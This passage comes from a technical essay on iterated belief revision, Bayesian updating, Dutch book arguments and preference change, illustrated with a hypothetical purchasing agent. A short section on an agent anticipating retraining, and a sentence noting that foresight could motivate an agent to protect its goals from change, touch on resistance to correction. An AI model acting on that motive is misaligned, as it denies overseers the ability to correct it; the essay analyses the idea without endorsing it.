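| DP3 | If $p \in B(E*q)$, then $p \in B((E*p)*q)$ | Where $p$ is true in $x$ and false in $y$: if $x < y$, then $x <' y$ |
| DP4 | If $\neg p \notin B(E*q)$, then $\neg p \notin B((E*p)*q)$ | Where $p$ is true in $x$ and false in $y$: if $x \le y$, then $x \le' y$ |

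Under DP1, a more specific message makes an earlier, vaguer one redundant. An agent that hears "the vendor ships from overseas" and then "the vendor ships from Vietnam" should end up with the same beliefs as if it had heard only the second. DP2 applies the same rule when the second message contradicts the first. DP3 and DP4 prevent evidence for $p$ from counting against $p$. If the agent would believe $p$ after learning $q$, DP3 requires that it also believe $p$ after learning $p$ and then $q$. DP4 requires the same for considering $p$ possible.

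Under DP1 to DP4, revising by $p$ preserves the order among situations where $p$ is true and the order among situations where it is false. Situations where $p$ is true can move up relative to the others, but never down. DP2, which preserves the order where $p$ is false, rules out the forgetful rule that drops all old beliefs when $p$ conflicts with them. Jin and Thielscher (2006) proved in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* that this rule satisfies DP1, DP3 and DP4 but not DP2.

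The postulates also allow a message's wording to affect later revisions. AGM's Extensionality requires the agent to hold the same beliefs after reading "approved" as after reading "not unapproved", but Booth and Meyer show that the underlying rankings may still differ. A later correction could then have different effects depending on which phrase the agent had read. Booth and Meyer propose a stronger postulate that requires logically equivalent messages to produce the same ranking.

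### Three ways to shift the ranking

The Darwiche-Pearl postulates don't say how far the $p$-situations should move up. Three well-known operators give different answers.

**Natural revision**, due to Craig Boutilier, changes the ranking as little as possible. It moves the most plausible $p$-situations to the top and leaves everything else in place.

Abhaya Nayak's **lexicographic revision** moves every situation where $p$ is true above every situation where $p$ is false. It changes the ranking as much as the postulates allow.

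Booth and Meyer's **restrained revision** also moves the most plausible $p$-situations to the top. Among the remaining situations, it keeps every strict preference and breaks ties in favour of those where $p$ is true (*On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, 2018).

Suppose the purchasing agent begins in January with a flat ranking, in which all four situations are equally plausible. The table shows its ranking after each message, with the most plausible situation first and ties in brackets.

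| Message | Natural | Lexicographic | Restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: approved | (AO AD), (UO UD) | (AO AD), (UO UD) | (AO AD), (UO UD) |
| February: overseas | AO, AD, (UO UD) | AO, UO, AD, UD | AO, AD, UO, UD |
| March: not approved | (UO UD), AO, AD | UO, UD, AO, AD | UO, AO, AD, UD |

Under natural revision, the agent no longer has an opinion on where the vendor ships from, although nothing it learned in March counted against "overseas". Because the agent was certain of the approval in February, natural revision moved only AO that month and left UO tied with UD. In general, if a new message contradicts what the agent believes after the previous one, natural revision treats the previous message as if it had never arrived. Lexicographic and restrained revision both moved UO above UD in February, so under either rule the agent still believes "overseas".

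Natural revision also keeps it if the first two messages arrive in the other order. After "overseas" the ranking is (AO UO), (AD UD). After "approved" it is AO, UO, (AD UD), and after "not approved" it is UO, AO, (AD UD). In both orders, the agent receives the same three messages and has the same beliefs after the second one.

Darwiche and Pearl criticised natural revision with a similar example, which Jin and Thielscher retell. An observer sees what appears to be a bird, sees that it is red, and then hears from an expert that it is a mammal. Under natural revision, the observer stops believing that the animal is red. Natural revision changes the ranking least, but here it loses a belief that lexicographic revision, which changes the ranking most, would keep. An instruction to "change as little as possible" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear whether it applies to beliefs or to the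 ranking.

The other two operators also have weaknesses. Suppose that in April the agent learns that the vendor has always shipped from a domestic warehouse. Under lexicographic revision the best remaining situation is UD, so the vendor stays unapproved. Under restrained revision it is AD, so the agent again believes that the vendor is approved, even though the accounts department has withdrawn the approval. Restrained revision moved only UO to the top in March, so the agent loses the correction when it stops believing that the vendor ships from overseas.

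Lexicographic revision has the opposite fault of giving every new message too much weight. Suppose the March message had said only that no vendor is both approved and overseas. The agent would keep its belief that the vendor is overseas, which it learned later, and give up its belief that the vendor is approved, even if the approval came from the company's own list and the overseas claim came from an unreliable website. Jin and Thielscher say lexicographic revision is arguably suitable only for an agent that fully trusts its new evidence.

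### The Independence postulate

Natural revision satisfies all four Darwiche-Pearl postulates, so excluding it takes another one. Booth and Meyer proposed a suitable condition, and Jin and Thielscher call it Independence:

$$\text{If } \neg p \notin B(E*q), \text{ then } p \in B((E*p)*q)$$

Independence requires that an agent that learns $p$ and then $q$ still believe $p$ if learning $q$ alone would have left $p$ possible. In terms of the ranking, if $p$ is true in $x$ and false in $y$, and $x \le y$ before the agent learns $p$, then $x <' y$ afterwards. In January, hearing "not approved" would have left "overseas" possible because UO and UD were tied, so the February message has to break that tie. DP4 requires only that UO not fall below UD, and natural revision satisfies this. Lexicographic and restrained revision satisfy Independence.

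Huber thinks the idea behind the postulate is right but finds Jin and Thielscher's version too strong. Under their version, a belief is independent of a claim if the agent would keep the belief after learning that the claim is false. But a football fan may hear that the captain is unfit and still expect the team to win, even though the captain's fitness matters to the result. The news weakens the fan's belief without removing it, and AGM cannot represent this change because it treats beliefs as all-or-nothing.

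There are also cases in which natural revision seems to give the right answer. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, describes a hunter who believes that a bird is red because a postman reported a red bird in a thicket. When the hunter finds no bird there, he no longer has a reason to believe the bird is red. A zoologist who has read that red birds are moving into the area still has a reason, whatever the postman saw. The purchasing agent could be in either position. If it copied "overseas" from the vendor's line on the mistaken list, the correction casts doubt on that too. If it read "overseas" on a shipping label, the correction is irrelevant. An operator that receives only the sentence "the vendor ships from overseas" lacks the information needed to distinguish these cases, which Doyle's stored reasons could provide.

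### When two facts arrive in one message

DP2 is the most disputed of the four postulates. Suppose the January message to the purchasing agent had read "the vendor is approved and ships from overseas", which is a single logical sentence, $a \wedge o$. The March message, $\neg a$, contradicts it, so DP2 requires the agent to end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had heard only $\neg a$. If the agent started from a flat ranking, it would then have no opinion about whether the vendor ships from overseas. Every operator that satisfies DP2 loses this fact, including lexicographic revision, which kept it when the same information came in two messages.

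Chandler and Booth (2025) discuss the original version of this objection, from Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*. An agent comes to believe that two parts of a circuit, an adder and a multiplier, both work. It then learns that the multiplier does not. It seems wrong for the agent to lose its belief about the adder as well.

One response is to weaken DP2 so that it applies only when the second message is exactly the negation of the first. Another, from James Delgrande and Yi Jin, keeps DP2 but has the agent revise by a set of sentences, $\{a, o\}$, instead of their conjunction. The agent's immediate beliefs are the same either way, but its ranking can differ, and so can its response to the next message.

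Chandler and Booth show one way to build such a ranking. The agent first revises separately by each sentence, which from a flat start gives two rankings:

1. Revising by "approved" gives (AO AD), (UO UD).
2. Revising by "overseas" gives (AO UO), (AD UD).

It then merges the two rankings by taking the top group from both, then the best of what remains, and so on, which gives (AO AD UO), UD. Finally, it revises by the conjunction so that it believes both sentences, which gives AO, (AD UO), UD. If the agent now learns that the vendor is not approved, UO is the best remaining situation, so the agent still believes the vendor is overseas. If it learns instead that the vendor is domestic, it still believes the vendor is approved.

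Treating two claims separately is not always right. Delgrande and Jin also proposed a postulate under which the agent keeps the remaining members of a set whenever they are logically compatible with the correction. Chandler and Booth reject it using a variation on the circuit example. If the agent is convinced that a friend ensured that the adder works if and only if the multiplier does, then on learning that one is broken, it should also stop believing that the other works.

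A revision record therefore has to show which claims should be kept or retracted together. The vendor's credit limit depends on its approval, so the agent should treat the two as a unit. The shipping origin doesn't depend on the approval, so it needs its own entry. A program that stored every sentence separately could leave the agent believing in a credit limit for an unapproved vendor. One that stored each message whole would lose the shipping origin when the agent retracted the approval. Agents that condense their daily notes, as OpenClaw's do, can merge separate facts into one sentence even though no one has decided that the facts depend on each other.

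### Ranking functions and reversible changes

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn replaced the ordering of situations with numbers. A ranking function $\kappa$ assigns each situation a whole number measuring how strongly the agent disbelieves it, and at least one situation gets 0. The rank of a sentence $p$, written $\kappa(p)$, is the lowest rank of any situation in which $p$ is true. The agent believes $p$ if $\kappa(\neg p)$ is above 0, and $\kappa(\neg p)$ measures how firm that belief is.

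An input now consists of a sentence $p$ and a firmness $n$. The new ranks are

$$\kappa'(x) = \begin{cases} \kappa(x) - \kappa(p) & \text{if } p \text{ is true in } x \\ \kappa(x) - \kappa(\neg p) + n & \text{if } p \text{ is false in } x \end{cases}$$

The situations where $p$ is true move together, as do those where it is false, so the distances within each group stay the same. Suppose the purchasing agent accepts "approved" with firmness 2, "overseas" with firmness 1 and "not approved" with firmness 3:

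| Situation | Start | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AD | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| UO | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| UD | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In March the agent still believes "overseas" with firmness 1. It can also reverse the March revision. If it revises by "approved" with firmness 2, the firmness that belief had in February, the ranks in the last column return to 0, 1, 2 and 3.

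Natural and lexicographic revision cannot be reversed, because different rankings can lead to the same result after the same message. Spohn's method can be reversed because it shifts two groups of situations by known amounts. To do so, the agent needs a record of the sentence and its previous firmness, since neither can be recovered from the new ranks. The agent can also remove a message from the middle of the series if it has recorded how far that message moved the two groups relative to each other, because these shifts add up. Reversal fails for a belief held with infinite firmness, since subtracting from infinity does not recover the old numbers.

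Ranking functions do not solve the problem of combined messages. If "approved and overseas" arrives as one sentence, UO and UD receive the same rank, and the March correction still removes "overseas".

The agent also needs a source for its numbers. Huber reports that Matthias Hild and Spohn argue that only numerical ranks can represent all the ways beliefs depend on each other and handle an unlimited series of revisions. Chandler and Booth are more reserved, describing the recent axiomatic foundations of the approach as poorly understood. Huber also describes a compromise in which the agent learns from each message only that it should hold one sentence at least as firmly as another. Sophia could accept that Tuesday is sunny at least as firmly as she doubts that forecasts are always reliable. A company could similarly specify that a message from accounts outweighs one from a vendor, without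 giving either a number.

### What an operator can never reach

Postulates specify how an operator must respond to particular messages. Liberatore instead asks which belief states the operator can reach through at least one series of messages.

Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision can each turn a flat ranking, where all situations are equally plausible, into any possible ranking. In the proof for natural revision, the agent revises by each group of tied situations in the target ranking, one at a time, starting with the least plausible. Each group goes to the top and pushes the earlier ones down. By a similar method, all three operators can reverse any ranking.

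None of the three can make two situations equally plausible once the agent has ranked one above the other, though they can split groups of tied situations. A purchasing agent that has put AO above AD can later reverse that order, but no message can make it rank the two equally again. If the accounts department wrote, "We no longer know where this vendor ships from", the agent would need contraction or a saved copy of its earlier ranking.

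Liberatore also proves that an operator cannot return to a flat ranking if it always accepts its input and changes nothing when the input is a tautology, a sentence that is true in every situation. In a flat ranking, every situation is among the most plausible, so an accepted input must be true in all of them. A revision that produced a flat ranking would therefore need a tautology as its input. Since a tautology changes nothing, the ranking must have been flat already.

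Some operators, including those Liberatore calls severe and very radical revision, can reach every ranking except the flat one. They do this by erasing distinctions between situations, including distinctions that may be unrelated to the new message. A designer who wants to make an agent neutral about one question through revision alone may therefore have to accept that it loses distinctions on other questions. Liberatore suggests combining operators, since one can do what another cannot.

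### Cost, and what the postulates leave open

A ranking covers every combination of facts, so its size doubles with each new yes-or-no question. Twenty questions give 1,048,576 situations. Instead of writing out the ranking, an agent can store the messages it has received, in order, as its belief state and work out the result when it needs one. *Representing states in iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2023) shows that a history of lexicographic revisions takes less space than the other forms it compares.

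*Can we forget how we learned?* (2024) studies redundancy in revision histories, some of which are far longer than others. In the purchasing agent's case, "overseas" followed by "not approved" produces the same lexicographic ranking as all three messages. The agent could therefore delete the January message to save space without changing its response to any future message. But the shorter list would be a poor record, because an auditor could no longer see why the agent placed orders in February.

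Even with compact storage, no known method performs AGM revision quickly in every case. Almeida and Casals class the problem as generally co-NP-complete.

Logicians have not agreed on a complete set of postulates. In *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019) proved that Parikh's relevance condition, one of the extra postulates that protect unrelated beliefs, is inconsistent "in a strong sense" with the Darwiche-Pearl postulates, so a designer cannot simply adopt both. They still call the Darwiche-Pearl approach dominant, and it remains the starting point for new work. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, extend it to groups of agents with beliefs about each other's beliefs. The simple operator they start from, a version of the forgetful rule,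 satisfies all but one of their extended Darwiche-Pearl postulates.

No postulate specifies an agent's initial ranking, and Almeida and Casals note that AGM gives little guidance on getting one from users, data or experts. Suppose the purchasing agent had started with a slight expectation that unapproved vendors are domestic, so that UO ranked just below the other three situations. After the same three messages, the agent still concludes under lexicographic revision that the vendor is overseas. Under restrained revision, it now concludes that the vendor is domestic, although the February message said the opposite. Both methods satisfy AGM, all four Darwiche-Pearl postulates and Independence. With Spohn's numbers, if the initial expectation has a strength of 1, the agent is undecided in March after a February message of firmness 1, but believes "overseas" after one of firmness 2.

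## Beliefs held as probabilities

Spohn's ranks measure how firmly an agent holds each belief. Philosophers and statisticians more often use probabilities for this, and they call an agent's probability for a claim its credence. An agent with credences can become less sure of a claim without giving it up, as Huber's football fan does on hearing that the captain is unfit.

### Conditionalization

Suppose the purchasing agent has ordered a part. Let $E$ be "the vendor confirms the order today" and $H$ be "the part arrives by Friday". The agent gives $E$ a probability of 0.5, and gives $E$ and $H$ together a probability of 0.3. Its probability for $H$ given $E$ is then

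$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \wedge E)}{P(E)} = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.6$$

Conditionalization is the rule that when an agent learns $E$, its new probability for any claim should be its old probability for that claim given $E$. When the confirmation arrives, the agent's probability for $H$ becomes 0.6. The philosopher Gallow limits the rule to cases where experience justifies certainty in $E$ and in "nothing stronger, and nothing else". An agent that reads an e-mail also learns who sent it, so $E$ has to include the sender if that affects the probability of $H$.

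The order of the evidence makes no difference. If the agent learns $E$ and then $F$, its final probability for $H$ is

$$\frac{P(H \wedge E \wedge F)/P(E)}{P(E \wedge F)/P(E)} = P(H \mid E \wedge F)$$

$P(E)$ cancels, and learning $F$ first gives the same result. Conditioning on a message removes the situations in which it is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so the order of the messages doesn't matter. Natural revision lacks this property, which is why the purchasing agent could lose its belief in "overseas" under one order and keep it under the other.

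However, once the agent conditionalizes on a claim, that claim keeps probability 1 forever, so it is as permanent as a belief accepted by radical revision. The purchasing agent can avoid making the vendor's approval permanent if, in January, it conditionalizes only on "the January list names the vendor", which the March correction doesn't contradict.

### A bet against a plan

The best-known argument for conditionalization is David Lewis's, which Paul Teller published in 1973. It uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together guarantee it a loss. As *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) explains, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had used such bets to argue that an agent's credences at any one time should obey the laws of probability. Lewis's Dutch book is diachronic, meaning that its bets take place at different times.

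Suppose the purchasing agent has the probabilities above but plans to hold $H$ at 0.5 after learning $E$. The argument has five premises:

1. An agent with probability $p$ for a claim considers $p$ dollars a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a bet that pays \$1 if the claim is true. If the bookmaker will cancel the bet and return the money unless $E$ occurs, the fair price for a bet on $H$ is $P(H \mid E)$.
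2. The agent will follow its plan, and the bookmaker knows what the plan is.
3. The agent will learn whether $E$ is true.
4. The agent accepts bets it considers fair, and if it considers two bets fair separately, it also considers them fair together.
5. A rational agent is not open to a series of bets that guarantees it a loss.

The agent first buys the conditional bet on $H$ for 60 cents and bets 5 cents on $E$ at even odds. If $E$ occurs, it sells the bet on $H$ back at its new price of 50 cents.

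| | $E$ occurs | $E$ does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet on $H$ | −60 | 0 |
| Sale of that bet | +50 | no sale |
| Even bet on $E$ | +5 | −5 |
| Total in cents | −5 | −5 |

Whether the part arrives by Friday no longer matters, because the agent has already sold its bet on $H$. In general, if the agent plans to give $H$ probability $q$ after learning $E$, the bookmaker can guarantee a profit of $P(E) \times |P(H \mid E) - q|$ for each dollar staked on $H$. The profit is zero only if the agent plans to conditionalize. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott 2008) gives an example in the other direction, in which the agent sells a bet for 50 cents and later pays 60 cents for the same bet. With a side bet, the agent always loses 2 cents.

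Some critics doubt that an agent that would accept each of two bets separately must also accept them together. Maher (1992) avoids this assumption in a similar argument in *Diachronic Rationality* by combining the opening bets into one. Here the combined bet would pay the agent 45 cents if $E$ and $H$ are both true, cost it 55 cents if only $E$ is true, and cost it 5 cents if $E$ is false. Its expected value is zero, so the agent considers it fair as a single bet.

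The third premise can fail in ordinary ways. For example, the vendor's confirmation might go into a file that the agent never loads. $E$ is then true, but the agent doesn't change its probability for $H$ or sell its bet, and it gains 45 cents if the part arrives by Friday. Gallow objects more generally that diachronic Dutch book arguments conflict with the view that an agent's new beliefs should depend only on its prior beliefs and its evidence, and he concludes that the arguments are invalid.

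### Trusting one's future opinions

The fifth premise is harder to defend, because a similar argument supports a principle with convincing counterexamples. Bas van Fraassen proposed the principle in 1984 and called it Reflection. If $P$ is the agent's probability now and $P_t$ its probability at a later time $t$, Reflection requires that

$$P(A \mid P_t(A) = r) = r$$

Under the Reflection principle, if an agent supposes that it will later give $A$ a probability of $r$, its probability for $A$ on that supposition should be $r$ now. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, roughly equates this with requiring an agent's current credence to equal its expected future credence. Suppose the purchasing agent gives the vendor a 0.5 chance of confirming, and its probability for $H$ is 0.6 if the vendor confirms and 0.2 if not. Its current probability for $H$ is then 0.4. If it plans to conditionalize, its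 expected future probability is also 0.4. If it plans to move to only 0.5 after a confirmation, its expected future probability is 0.35, which violates Reflection.

An agent that foresees forgetting something also violates Reflection. Someone who has just eaten soup is certain that she had soup tonight. She expects that in a year she will have forgotten, and will estimate the probability from how often she eats soup, perhaps 10%. Reflection would require her to be only 10% confident now.

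In Maher's main example, you are sure that you can't drive safely after ten drinks, but also sure that after ten drinks you would think you could. You are right to distrust that later opinion, yet a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against you. Suppose there is a 50% chance that you will have the drinks tonight. The first bet costs you 1 unit if you stay sober. If you drink, it pays you 2 units if you can't drive safely and costs you 2 if you can. Its expected value is half a unit, so it looks worth taking. If you do drink, the bookmaker then offers a second bet that pays you 1 unit if you can drive safely and costs you 3 if you can't. You accept it because you now think you can, so you lose 1 unit whatever happens.

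In another of Maher's examples, a pill makes you certain how a coin will land, but you don't know whether you will become certain of heads or of tails. You can bet on the result, winning \$1 if you are right and losing \$2 if you are wrong. The pill gives you no information about the coin, so by your current estimate, betting after taking it would lose you 50 cents on average. If Reflection held, though, you would expect to win any bet you made after taking the pill, so you ought to take it.

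Van Fraassen defended Reflection by comparing a credence to a commitment. He argued that saying you might not stand by a later opinion undermines your integrity, just as it would to say you might promise to marry someone and not do it. Maher answered that a better comparison is with someone who says it would be foolish ever to promise to marry that person. She is declining to endorse a promise she might make, not planning to break one. Van Fraassen (1995) later replied to his critics without relying on Dutch books. He compared most of their examples to Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would impair his judgement.

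### When a guaranteed loss shows a fault

An agent that buys a bet for 60 cents on Monday and sells it for 50 on Tuesday has lost money, but it may just have changed its mind. A bookmaker could make the same profit from two employees of one company by selling to the more confident one and buying from the other, even if both are rational. Maher endorses David Christensen's argument that an agent can be open to a diachronic Dutch book without being irrational.

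Lewis's argument is stronger than this comparison suggests because it is about plans. On Monday the agent thinks $H$ is worth 60 cents if $E$ occurs but plans to sell at 50 cents if $E$ occurs, so two attitudes it holds at the same time conflict. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* describes the conclusion as a norm about how an agent should plan to update. An agent that had no such plan but reconsidered on Tuesday and ended at 0.5 would not give the bookmaker a guaranteed profit, because nobody could know on Monday whether it would end above or below 0.6.

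Even an agent with such a plan can avoid the loss. Maher points out that it can look ahead, see that it would accept the second bet, and decline the first. He uses this reply against the argument for Reflection, but it works equally well against Lewis's bets. The purchasing agent can work out on Monday that it will lose 5 cents either way if it starts betting.

The plan is still bad by the agent's own estimates. Suppose that after the vendor confirms, someone offers the agent a bet on $H$ for 55 cents. On Monday the agent would expect to gain 5 cents from accepting it, but under its plan it will refuse. The agent therefore expects to do worse than if it conditionalized, even though no bookmaker is exploiting it. This is close to Maher's view that, under suitable conditions, carrying out a shift that violates Reflection is irrational. He treats the requirement to conditionalize as a special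 case. Foreseeing a bad shift is not irrational, because the drinker may foresee it without choosing it.

Briggs proposed a test to separate Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal only self-doubt. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* responds that the test demands too much and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. The debate continued in *Reflection and conditionalization* (van Fraassen, 2023), which comments on work by Michael Rescorla. Rescorla had weakened both the idea of a sure loss and the assumption that agents know their own beliefs, which is doubtful for a language model.

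A guaranteed loss is therefore good evidence against a plan that the agent can choose, but weak evidence against a change it merely foresees.

### A system that expects retraining

Suppose the purchasing agent knows in May that the company will fine-tune it in June on its past orders. It gives "the overseas vendor is reliable" a probability of 0.6 and expects to give it 0.9 after the training. Reflection would require it to move to 0.9 in May, before seeing any new evidence.

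Maher suggests that regarding a shift in probability as learning is the same as satisfying Reflection for that shift. The agent can apply this to the June training by asking how likely it now thinks the vendor is to be reliable, supposing the training leaves its probability at 0.9. If the training data include delivery records it hasn't seen, ending at 0.9 would be a sign that the records are good, so its answer should be 0.9. If the training only reinforces its past choices, its answer should stay at 0.6. The training would then be like the coin pill, making the agent more confident without giving it a reason to be.

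If an agent regards a coming round of training as learning, it cannot be certain which way its opinion will move. Suppose it now gives a claim a probability of 0.6. Its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, have to average 0.6, so it might expect a two-thirds chance of ending at 0.9 and a one-third chance of ending at 0. If it is certain that it will end at 0.9, either it has evidence it hasn't used yet or the training will do something other than inform it.

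This test depends on the agent's own current probabilities, which may be wrong. A company might retrain an overconfident agent to make it more cautious, and the agent might see this as a distortion. But if it trusts the company's judgement, it should treat the training as evidence that it was overconfident. Either way, a record of the June training should say which data the company used and why, so that someone can later check whether the agent had grounds for its new opinion. An agent that expects to forget something should write down its evidence first.

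### Uncertain evidence

Messages often leave an agent uncertain. Let $E$ now mean "the vendor is approved" and $F$ mean "the vendor has passed a safety audit". A blurred scan might raise the purchasing agent's probability for $E$ from 0.5 to 0.8 without making the agent certain of anything it could put into words.

Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for such cases, now known as Jeffrey conditioning. The agent divides the possibilities into cases $E_1, E_2, \ldots$, exactly one of which is true, and its experience gives each case a new probability $q_i$. For any other claim $H$,

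$$P'(H) = \sum_i q_i \, P(H \mid E_i)$$

After the scan, $P'(H)$ is $0.8\,P(H \mid E) + 0.2\,P(H \mid \neg E)$. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which one $q_i$ is 1. Both rules assume rigidity, meaning that the experience doesn't change the agent's probabilities given each case. Bradley's *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022), which also applies the rule to preferences, argues that rigidity can fail when a new belief gives the agent grounds to change its conditional beliefs. He concludes that these rules are tools of judgement and not valid rules of inference.

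Unlike conditionalization, Jeffrey conditioning can depend on order. Suppose the scan moves $E$ to 0.8 and a rumour about a failed audit moves $F$ to 0.3:

| | $E$ and $F$ | $E$ only | $F$ only | Neither | $P(E)$ | $P(F)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $E$ to 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| then $F$ to 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
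| Start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $F$ to 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| then $E$ to 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The agent ends at 0.63 for $E$ and 0.30 for $F$ if the rumour comes last, and at 0.80 and 0.52 if it comes first. In each order, the last message sets its proposition to exactly the probability it specifies. But the two orders don't involve the same evidence. $E$ and $F$ tend to be true together, so moving $E$ to 0.80 first also raises $F$ from 0.50 to 0.68. Lowering $F$ to 0.30 from there takes much stronger evidence than lowering it from 0.50.

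### Recording the strength of the evidence

In 1978 Hartry Field proposed describing an uncertain input by its strength rather than by the probability it produces. One way to measure strength is the Bayes factor, the new odds of a claim divided by its old odds. The scan raised the probability of $E$ from 0.5 to 0.8, which raised its odds from 1 to 4, so the scan's Bayes factor is 4. If the agent hears the rumour first, the probability of $F$ falls from 0.5 to 0.3, which is a factor of 3/7. To apply a factor, the agent multiplies the probability of every situation where the claim is true by that factor, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

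Multiplying the $E$-situations by 4 and the $F$-situations by 3/7, in either order, leaves the agent at about 0.71 for $E$ and 0.48 for $F$. The agent can also undo the scan by multiplying the $E$-situations by 1/4, even after it has heard the rumour. This leaves $E$ at 0.38 and $F$ at 0.30, as if the scan had never arrived. Spohn's ranks allow the same kind of removal, but with addition instead of multiplication.

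To undo a change in a probability, an agent needs the factor by which the change multiplied the odds. It can calculate that factor from the log entry "approval raised from 0.5 to 0.8", but not from "approval now 0.8". No finite factor on the odds can raise a probability from 0.5 to 1, so an agent that may need to undo a change should not record uncertain evidence as certain.

Agents that share opinions face a similar problem. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider someone who gives a claim 40% and reads a columnist who gives it 80%. They show that, under some neutral assumptions, only a multiplicative method ensures that the order in which the reader encounters such opinions doesn't matter under Jeffrey conditioning. This method multiplies the reader's odds by 4, the columnist's odds, which raises the reader's probability to about 73%, compared with 60% from averaging. This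 could mislead an agent if the other opinion rests on evidence the agent has already counted.

Even a Bayes factor depends on what the observer already believes, as well as on the evidence. *Bayes factors* gives an example in which the same observation can have a factor of 8, 1 or about 0.44. The factor is about 0.44 if the observer has reason to think the light makes green things look blue and blue things look green. Counting the same evidence twice also causes errors. If the purchasing agent looked at the same scan twice and applied a factor of 4 each time, it would raise $E$ from 0.5 to about 0.94 without having learned anything new.

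In *Bayes rules all*, Gyenis suggests that Jeffrey conditioning is better understood as a way to update on evidence that is certain but unspecified. On this reading, the agent is certain of something about the scan, and the 0.8 summarises the effect of that evidence. If the agent can specify the evidence, it can store it and conditionalize on it, and the order of updates no longer matters. The agent would still need to judge how likely such a scan is if the vendor is approved and if it is not.

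The record should therefore keep the scan, its source, the factor the agent applied and the assumptions behind that factor. If the company later discovers that the scan is a forgery by someone who didn't know the vendor's status, the scan is no longer evidence either way. The agent can then replace the factor of 4 with 1 and recalculate, keeping what it learned from the rumour.

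## Rules for revising goals

In March the purchasing agent gives up a false belief, but the manager's April instruction to put delivery time above price reflects a change in what the company wants. No fact makes the new ranking correct and the old one incorrect, so a rule for revising goals cannot aim at truth.

Some apparent changes of goal are changes of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants to eat sushi until she learns that the fish is old. She wants the same things from a meal as before, and the rules for revising beliefs already cover her case. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, distinguish these cases from changes in fundamental preferences, on which an agent's other preferences are based. They argue that fundamental preferences sometimes change too, and those changes need rules of their own.

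### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

One possible test of coherence is whether an agent loses money by changing its mind. Say the purchasing agent holds contract B, with a fast but expensive supplier, while price is still its top priority. It pays €10 to exchange B for contract A, with a slow but cheap one. The next day the manager puts delivery time first, and the agent pays another €10 to exchange A for B. It now has the contract it started with and €20 less.

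An agent can also lose money this way without changing its preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time, it will pay for each trade around the circle and can then go around again. Its preferences are incoherent on any single day, unlike those of the purchasing agent, whose exchanges were each good by the ranking it had at the time.

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that economists usually call an agent rational if its preferences are complete and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C) and its choices serve those preferences. This definition does not require an agent to agree with its past self. They compare the agent's earlier and later selves to two people who disagree.

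The analogy is imperfect because two strangers don't share a bank account, whereas the company paid for both exchanges. Whether the agent made an error depends on what it knew. If it couldn't have foreseen the manager's instruction, it planned as well as it could. If it knew on the first day that it would want B back on the second, it should have declined the first exchange, unless holding A for a day was worth the money. It was going to end up with B either way, and even by its original ranking, B is better than B with €20 less.

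Miller and Yampolskiy describe an agent whose change of preference is entirely predictable. It divides the value of any payment by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Tuesday it will choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 8 and 10, so it wants to wait. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the smaller payment. A naive agent plans on Monday as if it will wait. A sophisticated agent expects to take the smaller payment, and either plans around that or commits in advance to waiting.

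Foresight therefore prevents the pointless loss, but the two versions of the agent still disagree. The sophisticated agent on Monday may even work against the agent it will be on Tuesday, for example by paying for a contract it can't cancel. The same motive could lead an agent to protect its goals from any change. As with Dutch books, the loss is a reason to reject plans that ignore a foreseeable change, but it doesn't show that the change itself is a mistake.

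### Four kinds of preference change

Even without a true goal to aim at, an agent that accepts a new preference still has to fit it together with the old ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Ove Hansson identified four kinds of preference change in 1995:

- **Revision** adds a preference, as when the manager puts delivery time above price.
- **Contraction** removes a preference without adding its opposite. The manager might say that price no longer has to outrank warranty length, and leave the two unranked.
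- **Addition** brings in a new alternative. The company might start rating suppliers on safety, which the agent then has to rank against everything else.
- **Subtraction** takes an alternative out of consideration, as when every supplier offers the same warranty and the company stops comparing them.

Hansson wanted the preferences after a change to stay as similar as possible to those before it. Belief revision often keeps changes small by giving some beliefs priority over others. Hansson thought such priorities don't suit preferences, because an agent can usually accommodate a new comparison by moving either of the two items. To rank delivery time above price, the agent can move delivery time up the ranking or move price down. If warranty length used to rank between them, this choice determines whether it ends up above or below both.

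The purchasing agent has two rankings to revise, one of criteria such as price and another of the offers it receives. Logicians have developed "two-layer" models that represent these separately. The encyclopedia's example is Alice, who is looking for a flat and cares more about price than about neighbourhood. She prefers a flat she believes is cheap to one that is in a good neighbourhood but whose price she doesn't know. If she learns that the second flat is also cheap, she may prefer it instead, even though her criteria haven't changed.

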